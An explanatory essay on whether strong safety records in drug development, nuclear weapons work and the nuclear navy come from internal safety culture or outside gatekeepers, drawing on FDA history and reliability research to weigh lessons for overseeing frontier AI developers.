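# Do strong safety records in exploratory fields come from regulators or from internal culture?

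## Safety culture, gatekeepers and the three fields in dispute

In an exploratory field, people make things whose hazards nobody fully knows yet. Examples include drug development, nuclear weapons design, naval reactor design and, more recently, the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The first three are old enough to have a track record, so people who want to know whether AI companies could do dangerous research safely keep returning to them, but they disagree about what those records prove.

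One camp credits internal culture for strong safety records. It argues that drug makers, weapons laboratories and the nuclear navy show that a research organization can reach what safety researchers call a generative culture, in which people look for bad news and safety is part of ordinary work. The nuclear navy is the favorite example. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Nick Smith, who chaired a congressional research subcommittee, named the Navy's nuclear submarines and reactors as models for NASA, SpaceRef reported in *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA had already begun studying the Navy's methods. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), a joint team formed in August 2002 spent the rest of that year on the Navy's submarine safety program, and in January 2003 the exchange moved on to Naval Reactors, the office in charge of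 the fleet's reactors.

The other camp answers that none of these organizations became careful without outside pressure. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until a federal agency has accepted its evidence. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) describes the weapons plants early in the Cold War as having few regulations, little safety oversight, high output and "uncomfortably high" risks. Enforced rules and frequent audits came only in the late 1980s. Frontier AI developers need no prior approval for most of what they do. If this camp is right, a developer that copies the nuclear navy's habits without accepting comparable oversight will have left out the more important part of what made the navy safe.

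### What a safety culture is

A safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that decide how an organization notices, reports and acts on danger. The term came into wide use after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Allford, Wood and colleagues recount in *Safety culture, leadership and enforcement* that some observers took the operators' errors and breaches of procedure as signs of a poor safety culture. The term has never had an agreed meaning. Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, which draws on years of work with the oil company Shell, would reserve it for organizations that already take safety seriously. The wider sense, in which every organization has a safety culture, good or bad, allows a fairer test of whether safety cultures produce safety, because the narrow sense makes that claim close to true by definition.

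Todd La Porte, a political scientist who spent much of his career studying organizational culture, calls it a "slippery concept" in a passage quoted in *NASA Cultures* (2006). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as a part that can be installed. Culture affects which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate, but someone still has to carry them out. An engineer who feels free to halt a test also needs a way to halt it, and the test must be able to reveal the fault.

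The best-known classification is by the sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organizations by what they do with information. In a pathological organization, people hide information, shirk responsibility, cover up failures and punish those who bring bad news. In a bureaucratic organization, people who bring bad news are tolerated but may be ignored, each department looks after only its own area, and new ideas are seen as a nuisance. In a generative organization, people seek out information, train others to report bad news, share responsibility across departments and inquire into failures. In the version Geraghty reproduces in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, the main concerns of the three types are power, rules and performance respectively.

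Hudson, working with Westrum, expanded the three types into a ladder of five and renamed the middle type from "bureaucratic" to "calculative". To see how the levels differ, suppose a technician at a chemical plant reports that a relief valve stuck for a minute and then freed itself, with no harm done.

| Stage | Attitude, after Hudson | What becomes of the valve report |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Nobody cares unless someone catches us | The supervisor tells the technician to keep quiet |
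| Reactive | Safety matters after each accident | The supervisor shrugs, since nobody got hurt; a burst pipe would have set off a campaign |
| Calculative | We have a system for every hazard | A clerk logs the report, scores the risk and closes the file once a fitter has replaced the valve |
| Proactive | We work on the problems we still find | Engineers ask why the valve stuck and check every other valve of that make |
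| Generative | Safety is how we do business | The technician has already stopped the line, other sites hear the same day, and managers ask what else has gone unreported |

Hudson doubts that an organization can skip a rung, but his argument rests more on logic than on data, and his experience is mostly in oil and gas, with some in aviation. Allford and colleagues surveyed 252 people, most of them regulators or operators of hazardous sites, and fewer than half knew the ladder. Critics of the ladder mostly objected that no site has a single culture, since excellent teams work alongside mediocre ones. Respondents also noted that a culture may be different under pressure than on a quiet day. A drug company could thus be generative on the factory floor and reactive in its research division, and calling the whole firm "generative" would be misleading.

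A clean safety record does not establish that an organization has reached the top of the ladder, since Hudson grants that a merely calculative organization can build up an "impressive safety record". The organization's own description of its culture does not establish this either. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (*Report Volume I*, 2003) began its work, NASA briefed it on a philosophy under which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board found safety staff who often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have auditors of AI companies look past the written policy and ask whether anyone in the company searches for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

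### Four kinds of overseer

"Regulator" is too loose a term for the explanation that competes with internal culture. A gatekeeper is an outside body that must approve an activity or product before it can proceed. An inspector is an outside body that checks work already under way and can penalize what it finds, but its consent is not needed for work to begin. An advisory overseer can investigate, publish and recommend, but cannot order or forbid anything. An internal authority sits inside the parent organization and can overrule the managers responsible for schedule and output.

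NASA's history, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board tells it, shows why these differences matter. After three astronauts died in a ground-test fire in 1967, Congress created an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review the agency's plans. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended for funding on the programs and centers they were meant to check. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a mission. It proposed a "third key" system, in which a launch would need the approval of NASA, its contractor and an independent safety body. The Board thought this an imperfect solution but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down flight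 preparations. The panel, the office and the proposed body could all appear as safety oversight on an organization chart, but only the proposed body would have had the power to stop a launch.

The US bodies at the center of the dispute differ just as widely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a gatekeeper for new medicines. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an advisory overseer of the Energy Department's weapons plants. When the board issued a recommendation on nuclear safety oversight in May 2004, it was up to the department to respond, and the department accepted it two months later. Naval Reactors is an internal authority, part of the same Navy and Energy Department that build and run the reactors it oversees.

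These placements are provisional because real bodies mix their powers. The FDA inspects factories as well as licensing drugs, and an advisory board may get its way by publishing what it knows. Inspectors sometimes work on culture itself. Allford and colleagues describe European inspectors of hazardous chemical sites who can "nudge" a company that already wants to improve, by showing it what the best in its industry do, and who "push" or "force" others. Still, the view that regulators made the three fields safe combines at least three separate claims, about the power to refuse, public advice and command from within. The evidence could support one of these claims and contradict another.

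### Exploratory work and settled operation

Much of the research on organizations that stay safe concerns work that is not exploratory. In the mid-1980s, La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started a research group at Berkeley. Roberts describes its beginnings in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, and used the term "high-reliability organization" for one that runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

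Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists the five traits this school found. Such organizations study every known failure and near miss, and treat a period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They keep people of varied expertise on hand so that an odd event gets more than one interpretation. A small group constantly checks whether the system is behaving as expected given its inputs. Teams practice responding to surprises. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. These traits clearly resemble those of the generative rung, and Dietterich concludes that high-risk AI should be used only in organizations of this kind.

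Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the lessons apply to other organizations. The Berkeley group chose organizations for their good records, so its sample cannot show that their shared practices caused those records. The cases were also unusually favorable. La Porte and a co-author had themselves written that people in these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work and that their processes had become fairly stable. Safety also seldom competed with the mission. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can cancel flights in bad weather with little effect on its mission. A company that depends on selling new products has none of these advantages.

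The aircraft carrier is a disputed example. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, rated flight operations at sea as the least stable environment of any they had studied, whereas Leveson and colleagues call it quite stable, with only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. Both can be right, because the deck changes from minute to minute but the technology changes over decades, and the crew has thousands of landings on which to learn. Exploratory work lacks this long-term stability.

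A settled operation repeats a known task with known equipment, and mistakes usually show up soon. In exploratory work, the design itself may be dangerous, and then flawless execution gives no protection. Leveson and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a spurious but expected signal as they unfolded during descent. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though every component worked, because its designers had not foreseen how the parts would interact. Similarly, a factory can make ten million identical tablets of a drug that damages the heart. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a forum post of self-described rough notes, applies the point to AI research, where feedback is much slower than on a flight deck. It suggests that designing new aircraft would be a closer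 parallel than flying them.

Organizations can misjudge whether their work is exploratory or settled. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's list of causes included treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental and relying on past success instead of engineering tests. Each of the three disputed fields includes both kinds of work. Inventing a drug molecule is exploratory, while pressing it into tablets is largely settled. The same is true of designing a warhead and storing it, and of designing a reactor core and running it on patrol. A good safety record in the settled work is weak evidence about the exploratory work, which more closely resembles AI development.

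### A clean record and a low risk

A safety record is the known harm and near misses relative to the amount of activity. Risk is the chance and severity of harm, and where accidents are rare the two can differ greatly. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. If the chance of such a detonation had been a steady 1 percent a year, the probability of sixty years without one would have been 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 percent. Even at 5 percent a year, it would have been about one in twenty. Sixty years without an accidental detonation therefore rule out a very high risk but are consistent with a risk that few people would accept.

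Near misses add information because there are more of them than accidents, but they can support different conclusions. Leveson and colleagues observe that the close calls with nuclear weapons that political scientist Scott Sagan collected can be read as evidence of luck or as evidence that the defenses worked.

A safety record also depends on how much work is done and what is counted. Risk fell at the weapons plants when audits and enforced rules reached them in the late 1980s, but Matthews and colleagues attribute this partly to how little the plants were getting done. Hudson reports that a considerable part of the fall in lost-time injuries at one oil company came from moving injured people to restricted duties, which took them out of the figure. According to SpaceRef, the Navy claims that no submarine certified under its safety program has been lost to a safety or maintenance problem.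 That claim excludes uncertified submarines and losses from other causes.

Secrecy hides part of the record in two of the three fields, since outsiders can count only the weapons and reactor incidents that a government has disclosed or a researcher has uncovered. Silence inside an organization also hides incidents. A plant that punishes staff for reporting problems may log fewer near misses than one that trains them to report, and so look safer on paper. A long clean record can even raise the risk. Matthews and colleagues warn that organizations that have never had a serious accident begin to question the value of strict rules and relax oversight in favor of output.

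## How a culture or a gatekeeper could produce a safety record

Even where a good safety record reflects a low risk, its cause is open to dispute. There are at least four possible explanations, which differ in what they imply would happen if one factor changed and the rest stayed the same.

- Culture suffices. A generative organization would keep roughly the same record if no outside body could refuse its work.
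- The gatekeeper suffices. A competent body with the power to refuse would get a good record out of almost any organization, whatever its culture.
- The gatekeeper produces the culture. People inside the organization do most of the protective work, but they acquired their habits by having to satisfy a gatekeeper and would gradually lose them without one.
- A third factor produces both. Public dread, legal liability or a patient state customer made the organization careful and also brought the gatekeeper into being. Adding or removing the gatekeeper alone would change little.

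A visitor to a well-run plant could not easily tell whether a regulator had produced its safety culture or the culture had never needed a regulator. In either case, the visitor would find attentive staff and a regulator with few complaints.

In *New Strategies for Safety Regulators* (2005), Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, reports that top managers comply with safety rules mainly because they fear regulators and bad publicity. These fears are hard to separate, since a prosecution damages a company's reputation and a bad reputation adds to demands for prosecution. Personal liability seems to be a third factor. Australian directors had been personally liable for environmental offenses for decades but became liable for workplace safety offenses only later, and they worried far more about the environment. Personal liability can have this effect with or without a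 gatekeeper.

### The argument about AI developers, premise by premise

The short argument against relying on culture is that these fields are safe because of regulators and AI developers lack regulators, so their culture will not be enough. This does not follow, because culture might also have kept these fields safe, just as someone who stayed dry because of an umbrella might also have stayed dry in a raincoat. A valid version needs six premises, and different cases test different ones.

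1. The three fields have good safety records for the amount of dangerous work they do. All three cases test this, and the near accidents with nuclear weapons test it most severely.
2. Outside bodies had real power over the work that earned those records. Naval Reactors, an internal authority, and the weapons plants' advisory board are the hard cases here.
3. Those bodies caused much of the safety. Medicines offer the best test, because US law gave the FDA its power to refuse at known dates. Studies of inspection in other industries add larger samples.
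4. Nothing else, including a good culture, would have done the same job in their absence. Naval Reactors bears on this as well, since a strong internal authority might be the raincoat.
5. Frontier AI developers have no comparable body over them and no adequate substitute for one. The law as it stands in December 2026 and the developers' own conduct test this.
6. AI development is similar enough to the three fields for the lesson to carry over. The practical problems of designing a gatekeeper for AI test this.

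The fourth premise is the one most often left unstated, and the argument depends heavily on it. The argument can also fail at the first premise without helping the other side's case. If the weapons record owes a good deal to luck, for example, it is not evidence for either gatekeepers or culture.

### What a gatekeeper adds

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as the combined power to make a firm test its product and to decide from the results whether the firm may proceed. The obvious benefit is screening, since the regulator can keep poorly supported products off the market. Firms also anticipate the decision and drop weak products before the regulator has to refuse them.

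A regulator that can refuse approval also makes firms produce evidence. It usually sets a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests and runs them the way the regulator wants. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these tests and little from the decision itself. Drug companies have another reason to behave well, because they earn most from their newest products and will soon be applying for approval again. The regulator's leverage over any one product seems to weaken after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

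A gatekeeper also changes the competition between firms. Suppose one company spends two years testing a product and its rival spends none. If buyers cannot tell the two products apart, the careful company has given its rival a two-year head start and gained nothing. When nobody may sell without the tests, the careful company no longer falls behind by doing them. Buyers may also become more willing to try new products. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) set out to model this effect in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. Even a firm with an excellent culture might therefore want a gatekeeper to protect it from competitors with worse cultures.

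Gatekeeping depends on knowing what to test for. Drug regulators can look for liver damage because researchers have studied it for decades and can estimate how likely it is. In a newer field, the gatekeeper may not know which evidence to demand. It also has to be able to identify the product and the firm, and to tell whether a test has taken place. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

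### What a culture adds

People inside an organization see things that never appear on an application form. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) points out that workers are the people most likely to detect a safety problem at a nuclear plant. Hopkins similarly notes that an auditor can confirm that workers have had training without learning whether it was any good. Research on major accidents has found companies that had identified many hazards but missed the crucial one, and companies whose staff faithfully followed the wrong procedure.

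Insiders can also act sooner. An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the test that afternoon, whereas a gatekeeper may not see the result until the firm applies for approval. This matters most where the work is dangerous before there is any product, because a body that controls only sales cannot prevent an accident in the laboratory. Carpenter and Ezell observe that an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of misuse, but that someone could steal an unreleased AI model.

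These advantages depend on who can overrule whom. According to *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a discussion of Hopkins's work, BP's safety experts had little power before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They answered to commercial managers, who tended to put production first. After the spill, BP reversed this arrangement and gave safety staff a voice in the boardroom.

### A worked example

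Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of protection combine. Suppose a firm develops 100 products, 10 of them dangerous. Its culture leads it to drop 70 percent of the dangerous ones before anyone outside sees them, and the gatekeeper stops 80 percent of those that reach it.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Dangerous products released |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Culture alone | 10 × 0.3 | 3 |
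| Gatekeeper alone | 10 × 0.2 | 2 |
| Both, with independent errors | 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both, but the firm misses everything the gatekeeper misses | 2 shared misses | 2 |
| Both, and the firm becomes laxer (drops 40 percent) | 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Both, and the firm becomes stricter (drops 90 percent) | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |

The figure of 0.6 depends on the firm and the gatekeeper making unrelated mistakes. If the 2 dangerous products the gatekeeper would miss are always among the 3 the firm misses, both get through, and the firm's culture adds nothing to what the gatekeeper would achieve alone.

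Engineers face the same problem with backup systems. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that if each of two components has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million, but only if the failures are independent. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 lost power over the Indian Ocean because the plane flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

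In experiments, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than full independence would imply. Downer notes that designers with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs when given a problem in similar terms. A regulator that hires from the industry it oversees and relies on the industry's tests is probably also only partly independent. If so, the realistic figure in the example is between 0.6 and 2.

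### Substitutes or complements

In the last two rows of the table, the firm responds to the gatekeeper. If it relaxes because someone else will catch its mistakes, the gatekeeper is partly a substitute for the culture. The firm's own catch rate then falls from 70 percent to 40 percent, and the number of dangerous releases doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. If the firm becomes more careful because it has to defend its work, the gatekeeper and the culture are complements. Its catch rate then rises from 70 percent to 90 percent, and the number of dangerous releases falls to 0.2.

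The gatekeeper would still help if the firm relaxed this much. With culture alone the firm released 3 dangerous products, and with the gatekeeper it would release no more than 2 even if it stopped checking altogether. But a firm whose culture catches 95 percent of dangerous products would release 0.5 on its own, and 1.2 if a gatekeeper led it to relax and catch only 40 percent. In this simple model, a gatekeeper can make a firm's safety record worse only if the firm is better than the gatekeeper at finding danger. Few firms selling familiar products are likely to be better, though a generative organization doing work that outsiders barely understand might be.

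The case for expecting laxity draws on Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarizes the mechanisms. A single fault may disable every safeguard at once, people check less thoroughly when they know that others are checking too, and people take more risks when a system is safer. Norman's example of less thorough checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down.

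It is unclear how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustrative model of shirking, each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of every other guard, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each one added. The force then became far more effective than in Sagan's model, and its effectiveness eventually declined but never collapsed. No public data could settle which model was right. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated the mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*, shirking wasted effort and aggravated other faults, and risk-taking did not by itself make security worse. Recruiting infiltrators among the new guards did, but that has no close parallel in product approval.

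Bunn adds that having backup can make people try harder. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might fight. A company safety officer who expects to lose every argument with the production manager is in a similar position. Hopkins argues that such officers gain influence when they can appeal to a regulator, and that regulators should seek them out and raise their concerns with senior managers. The regulator then strengthens the firm's culture by changing who wins its internal disputes.

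A regulator can also demand a culture, as Norway did in 2002 when it began requiring oil companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture. *Regulating the intangible. Searching for safety culture in the Norwegian petroleum industry* found that both the regulator and the companies perceived benefits, but that the rule was unsuited to enforcement by command. Perceived benefits are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be. *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?* (2021), a review of transport and Norwegian oil, traces at least six links between such an initiative and fewer accidents, running from the rules through the regulator, managers, employees, shared habits and behavior to accidents. Any of these links can fail. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about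 53 percent of the time.

Outside rules sometimes become part of an organization's own standards. La Porte and Thomas (1995), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, found that a nuclear power plant had absorbed its regulator's constraints into a wider commitment to quality, where they might have expected staff to resist the regulator, try to co-opt it or do the minimum. Hopkins describes the opposite outcome, a "compliance mentality" in which employers follow the letter of detailed rules and stop thinking about the risks the rules were meant to control. Since both happen, whether a gatekeeper strengthens or weakens a culture has to be judged case by case.

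### Why a low refusal rate does not show that a gatekeeper is idle

A regulator that approves nearly everything can still make the public safer. In the worked example, when the gatekeeper's presence makes the firm stricter, 91 products reach the gatekeeper, 90 safe and 1 dangerous. It refuses 0.8 of them on average, or less than 1 percent. Only 0.2 dangerous products reach the public, compared with 3 if there were no gatekeeper. When the gatekeeper's presence makes the firm laxer, it refuses more products, 4.8 out of 96, or 5 percent, but the public is less safe than when the firm is stricter.

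Carpenter and Ting derive a similar result from a formal model in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. In the model, a firm knows more than the regulator about how promising its product is. It can run trials whose results everyone sees, apply for approval, or give up. Trials and applications both cost money. The regulator wants a higher standard than the firm does, and approves the product only if its expected quality is high enough, given the trial results and the firm's decision to apply.

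Suppose a first trial has failed, so the regulator would refuse an immediate application. In this invented example, which fits the model, another trial costs $2 million and an application $190 million. A firm with a weak product has a 1 in 9 chance of success in the next trial, and approval after a success would be worth $200 million. Before paying for the trial, its expected gain from continuing is ($200 million − $190 million) ÷ 9, or about $1.1 million. That is less than the trial costs, so it gives up. A firm with a strong product has a 2 in 9 chance of success, and approval would be worth $300 million. Its expected gain is about $24 million, so it carries on. The regulator can therefore infer that any firm applying after a failure and then a success has a strong product, and it approves them all. It refuses nobody and makes no mistakes, because the prospect of refusal has already led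 firms with weak products to give up.

This is only one of the outcomes the model allows. In others, some weak products get through, because the regulator can deter the worst ones but cannot reliably screen out those just below its standard. In Carpenter and Ting's data, companies had taken 16,723 drugs into human testing but had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7 percent, to the FDA for approval. The FDA isn't responsible for all of the other 83 percent, since many of those drugs would have failed anyway and some were still unresolved when the researchers counted. But judging the FDA only by how it treats applications ignores the stage at which most drugs drop out.

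A gatekeeper that approves everything may have no effect on safety. Its refusal rate cannot show whether it has one, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

### Four tests

Each explanation of a safety record predicts a different pattern when the gatekeeper's role varies.

| Explanation | Before and after a gatekeeper | A change in strictness | Same organization, inside and outside its reach | Different organizations under one gatekeeper |
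|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture suffices | Little change | Little change | Equally safe | Records vary with culture |
| Gatekeeper suffices | Prompt improvement | Record follows strictness | Less safe outside | Similar records |
| Gatekeeper produces culture | Slow improvement, as habits change | Record follows after a delay | Some of the care carries over | Records converge over time |
| Third factor produces both | Improvement begins earlier, or occurs elsewhere without a gatekeeper | Little change unless the third factor moves too | Equally safe where liability, dread or the customer is the same | Records vary with exposure to the third factor |

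The most natural test is to compare a field before and after a gatekeeper arrives, but the results are easy to misread. Governments often create gatekeepers after disasters, and a disaster frightens companies even without a new regulator. Hopkins concedes that it can be hard to separate the effects of an accident from those of the official response. Science also advances over time. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and experimental method, so some of the improvement in drug safety might have come without the agency. The most useful comparison is with a country or industry that had the same shock and the same science but no gatekeeper.

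Studying a change in an existing gatekeeper's strictness avoids some of these problems, because the organizations and their technology stay much the same. But if a regulator relaxes because products have become safer, a steady record afterwards does not show that strictness was useless. A change caused by a budget cut or a court ruling unrelated to safety is a better test. Researchers also have to wait long enough to see the effect, because staff trained under a strict regime may keep their habits for years after it ends.

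Comparing an organization's sites inside and outside a gatekeeper's reach holds much of its culture constant. Hopkins offers a rough version of this comparison, using international companies with sites under both strong and weak regulators. Some of their sites in developing countries report fewer lost-time injuries than their sites in rich ones. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that competition between managers within a company can partly substitute for a regulator. Hopkins notes that views differ on whether to believe the figures, which managers can improve by reclassifying injuries. Even if the figures are sound, regulators may deserve some of the credit, because habits that a strict regulator instilled at one site may have spread to the others.

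The last comparison, between organizations under the same gatekeeper, shows most clearly what a gatekeeper cannot do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Yet the Union of Concerned Scientists describes severe safety problems at Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers had become afraid to speak up. A statistical study for the NRC found that a plant's past performance was the most consistent predictor of its future performance on most indicators. Such lasting differences between plants are evidence that a gatekeeper is not enough, although some of them may come from equipment rather than culture. The comparison cannot show how much the NRC contributed to the plants' safety, because all of them operated under it.

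## Medicines: what the FDA's power to refuse has done

Congress gave the FDA its power to refuse new drugs in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, and exempted some similar products. Researchers can therefore compare the years before and after each law, and compare new drugs with the exempt products.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company can invent a molecule and test it on cells and animals without asking the FDA, but the agency can stop the testing from the first human dose onward.

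| Step | What the company does | What the FDA can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for human trials | Submits animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan | It has 30 days to block the trial; if it stays silent, the trial may begin |
| Phase 1 | Gives the drug to some 20 to 100 people, usually healthy, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose | It can halt the trial at any time |
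| Phase 2 | Looks for benefit and side effects in up to several hundred patients | It can halt the trial, or warn that the plan for the next phase would not support approval |
| Phase 3 | Compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of patients | It can halt the trial |
| Application | Submits all the results with a proposed label | It can decline to review an incomplete application |
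| Review | Answers questions and opens its factories to inspectors | It can refuse approval, ask for another trial, or insist on narrower uses and stronger warnings |
| After sale | Reports side effects and carries out any further studies the FDA requires | It can order new warnings or withdraw approval |

The application is massive, but little in it should surprise the FDA because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, it follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The agency has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the company bears the burden of proof throughout and the FDA can inspect its data and systems at will.

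Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients come to rely on it, and the FDA has to make the case against it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency's ability to act and its success in doing so both drop significantly at this point. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to fine companies that neglect required follow-up studies, but years later an FDA spokesperson told RAPS, the professional society for people in drug and device regulation, that it had not yet done so.

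### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that other firms already sold as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the flavor, smell and appearance of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

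The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, so even a modest regulator should catch this kind of error. Later poisonings count against the idea that the scandal alone would have taught companies to test their solvents. Diethylene glycol in contaminated syrups killed dozens of children in Haiti in the mid-1990s and more than 200 in Indonesia in 2022, when its danger had been common knowledge among chemists for 85 years. Indonesia did have a drug-licensing agency, but the power to refuse a drug does little good if nobody checks the ingredients that go into it.

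Thalidomide is a clearer test because the same drug came before different regulators within a few years. The West German firm Grünenthal began selling it in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative. West Germany did not require companies to prove a drug's safety to a regulator before selling it. Pregnant women took thalidomide for sleeplessness and nausea. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects, including thousands in West Germany and, by the FDA's count, 17 in the United States.

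The American company Richardson-Merrell had applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer was Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist new to the agency. She thought the safety evidence was thin and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She then read a British report of nerve damage in patients taking the drug and asked the company for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Kelsey and the company were still arguing when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961.

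This is strong evidence that a regulator can prevent a disaster that companies fail to prevent themselves, but weaker evidence that having a regulator is enough. Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale, yet it let thalidomide onto the market in 1961 and left it there until March 1962, months after the German withdrawal. Kelsey needed legal power to hold the drug back, but a less stubborn reviewer with the same power might have let it through. The habits of mind that make up a safety culture matter inside the regulator too.

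Richardson-Merrell also provides a rough comparison of how one firm behaved where the FDA could refuse a drug and where it had little control. The firm could not sell thalidomide, but the law barely touched experimental use, so it gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, many of whom kept poor records of who took them. Those tablets caused some of the American birth defects. Even where a regulator can refuse a drug, if it relies on the company's own tests, it depends on some honesty in the company. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell used falsified animal data to help win approval for MER/29, a cholesterol drug that turned out to cause cataracts. It later pleaded no contest to criminal charges.

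Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that closed several of these gaps. Companies now had to prove both that a drug was safe and that it worked. They could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected to it, and the agency gained control over experiments on people.

### How the prospect of refusal changed research

This power may have had its largest effect on work that the FDA never had to refuse. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's control over market entry let it shape how companies did science. Firms organized their research around the phases the FDA recognized, hired specialists in clinical trials and consulted reviewers early. The agency also helped define what companies and doctors meant by a proper trial, which Carpenter calls "conceptual power." In his account, the agency's reputation gave the threat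 of refusal much of its force.

A review of older medicines suggests how little companies had done to test whether their drugs worked without this pressure. After 1962, the FDA and panels from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed drugs that had entered the market since 1938, when companies had only had to show safety. By 1984, the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective for their claimed uses. Many came from reputable companies that had not found out whether their products worked, despite good intentions and a safety rule. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, argues more broadly that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them.

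All this fits the view that a gatekeeper produces culture, with two qualifications. First, Carpenter finds that FDA reviewers were already asking about effectiveness in the 1950s, and university pharmacologists were pressing for better trials in the same years, so 1962 is not a sharp dividing line. Second, the culture companies acquired may have been closer to calculative than generative, since a department can know exactly what evidence the FDA wants without looking for dangers the FDA has not thought of.

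### Products outside the gate

Pharmacies may mix medicines for individual patients without FDA approval, a practice known as compounding. By 2012 the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts was doing this on an industrial scale. It shipped steroid injections contaminated with fungus, and by October 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 753 infected people and 64 deaths. The FDA had inspected the company a decade earlier and sent it a warning letter in 2006, but had not stopped it. States had the main responsibility for pharmacies, and the extent of the FDA's authority was in dispute.

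The outbreak may not show what usually happens when drugs don't need approval, because the company was an extreme case. Courts later sent its head and its supervising pharmacist to prison. Contamination also gets into approved drugs. In 2007 and 2008 an adulterated ingredient from China entered supplies of heparin, an approved blood thinner, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The agency had never inspected the Chinese plant because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. Once a drug exists, making it is settled work, and regular inspections may do more for manufacturing safety than the original decision to approve the drug.

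Dietary supplements show what happens when the burden of proof falls on the regulator. Under a 1994 law, companies can sell most supplements without FDA approval, and the agency must show that a product is unsafe before removing it from the market. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after linking it to about 155 deaths. If ephedra had needed approval as a new drug, those seven years of argument would have taken place before companies could sell it.

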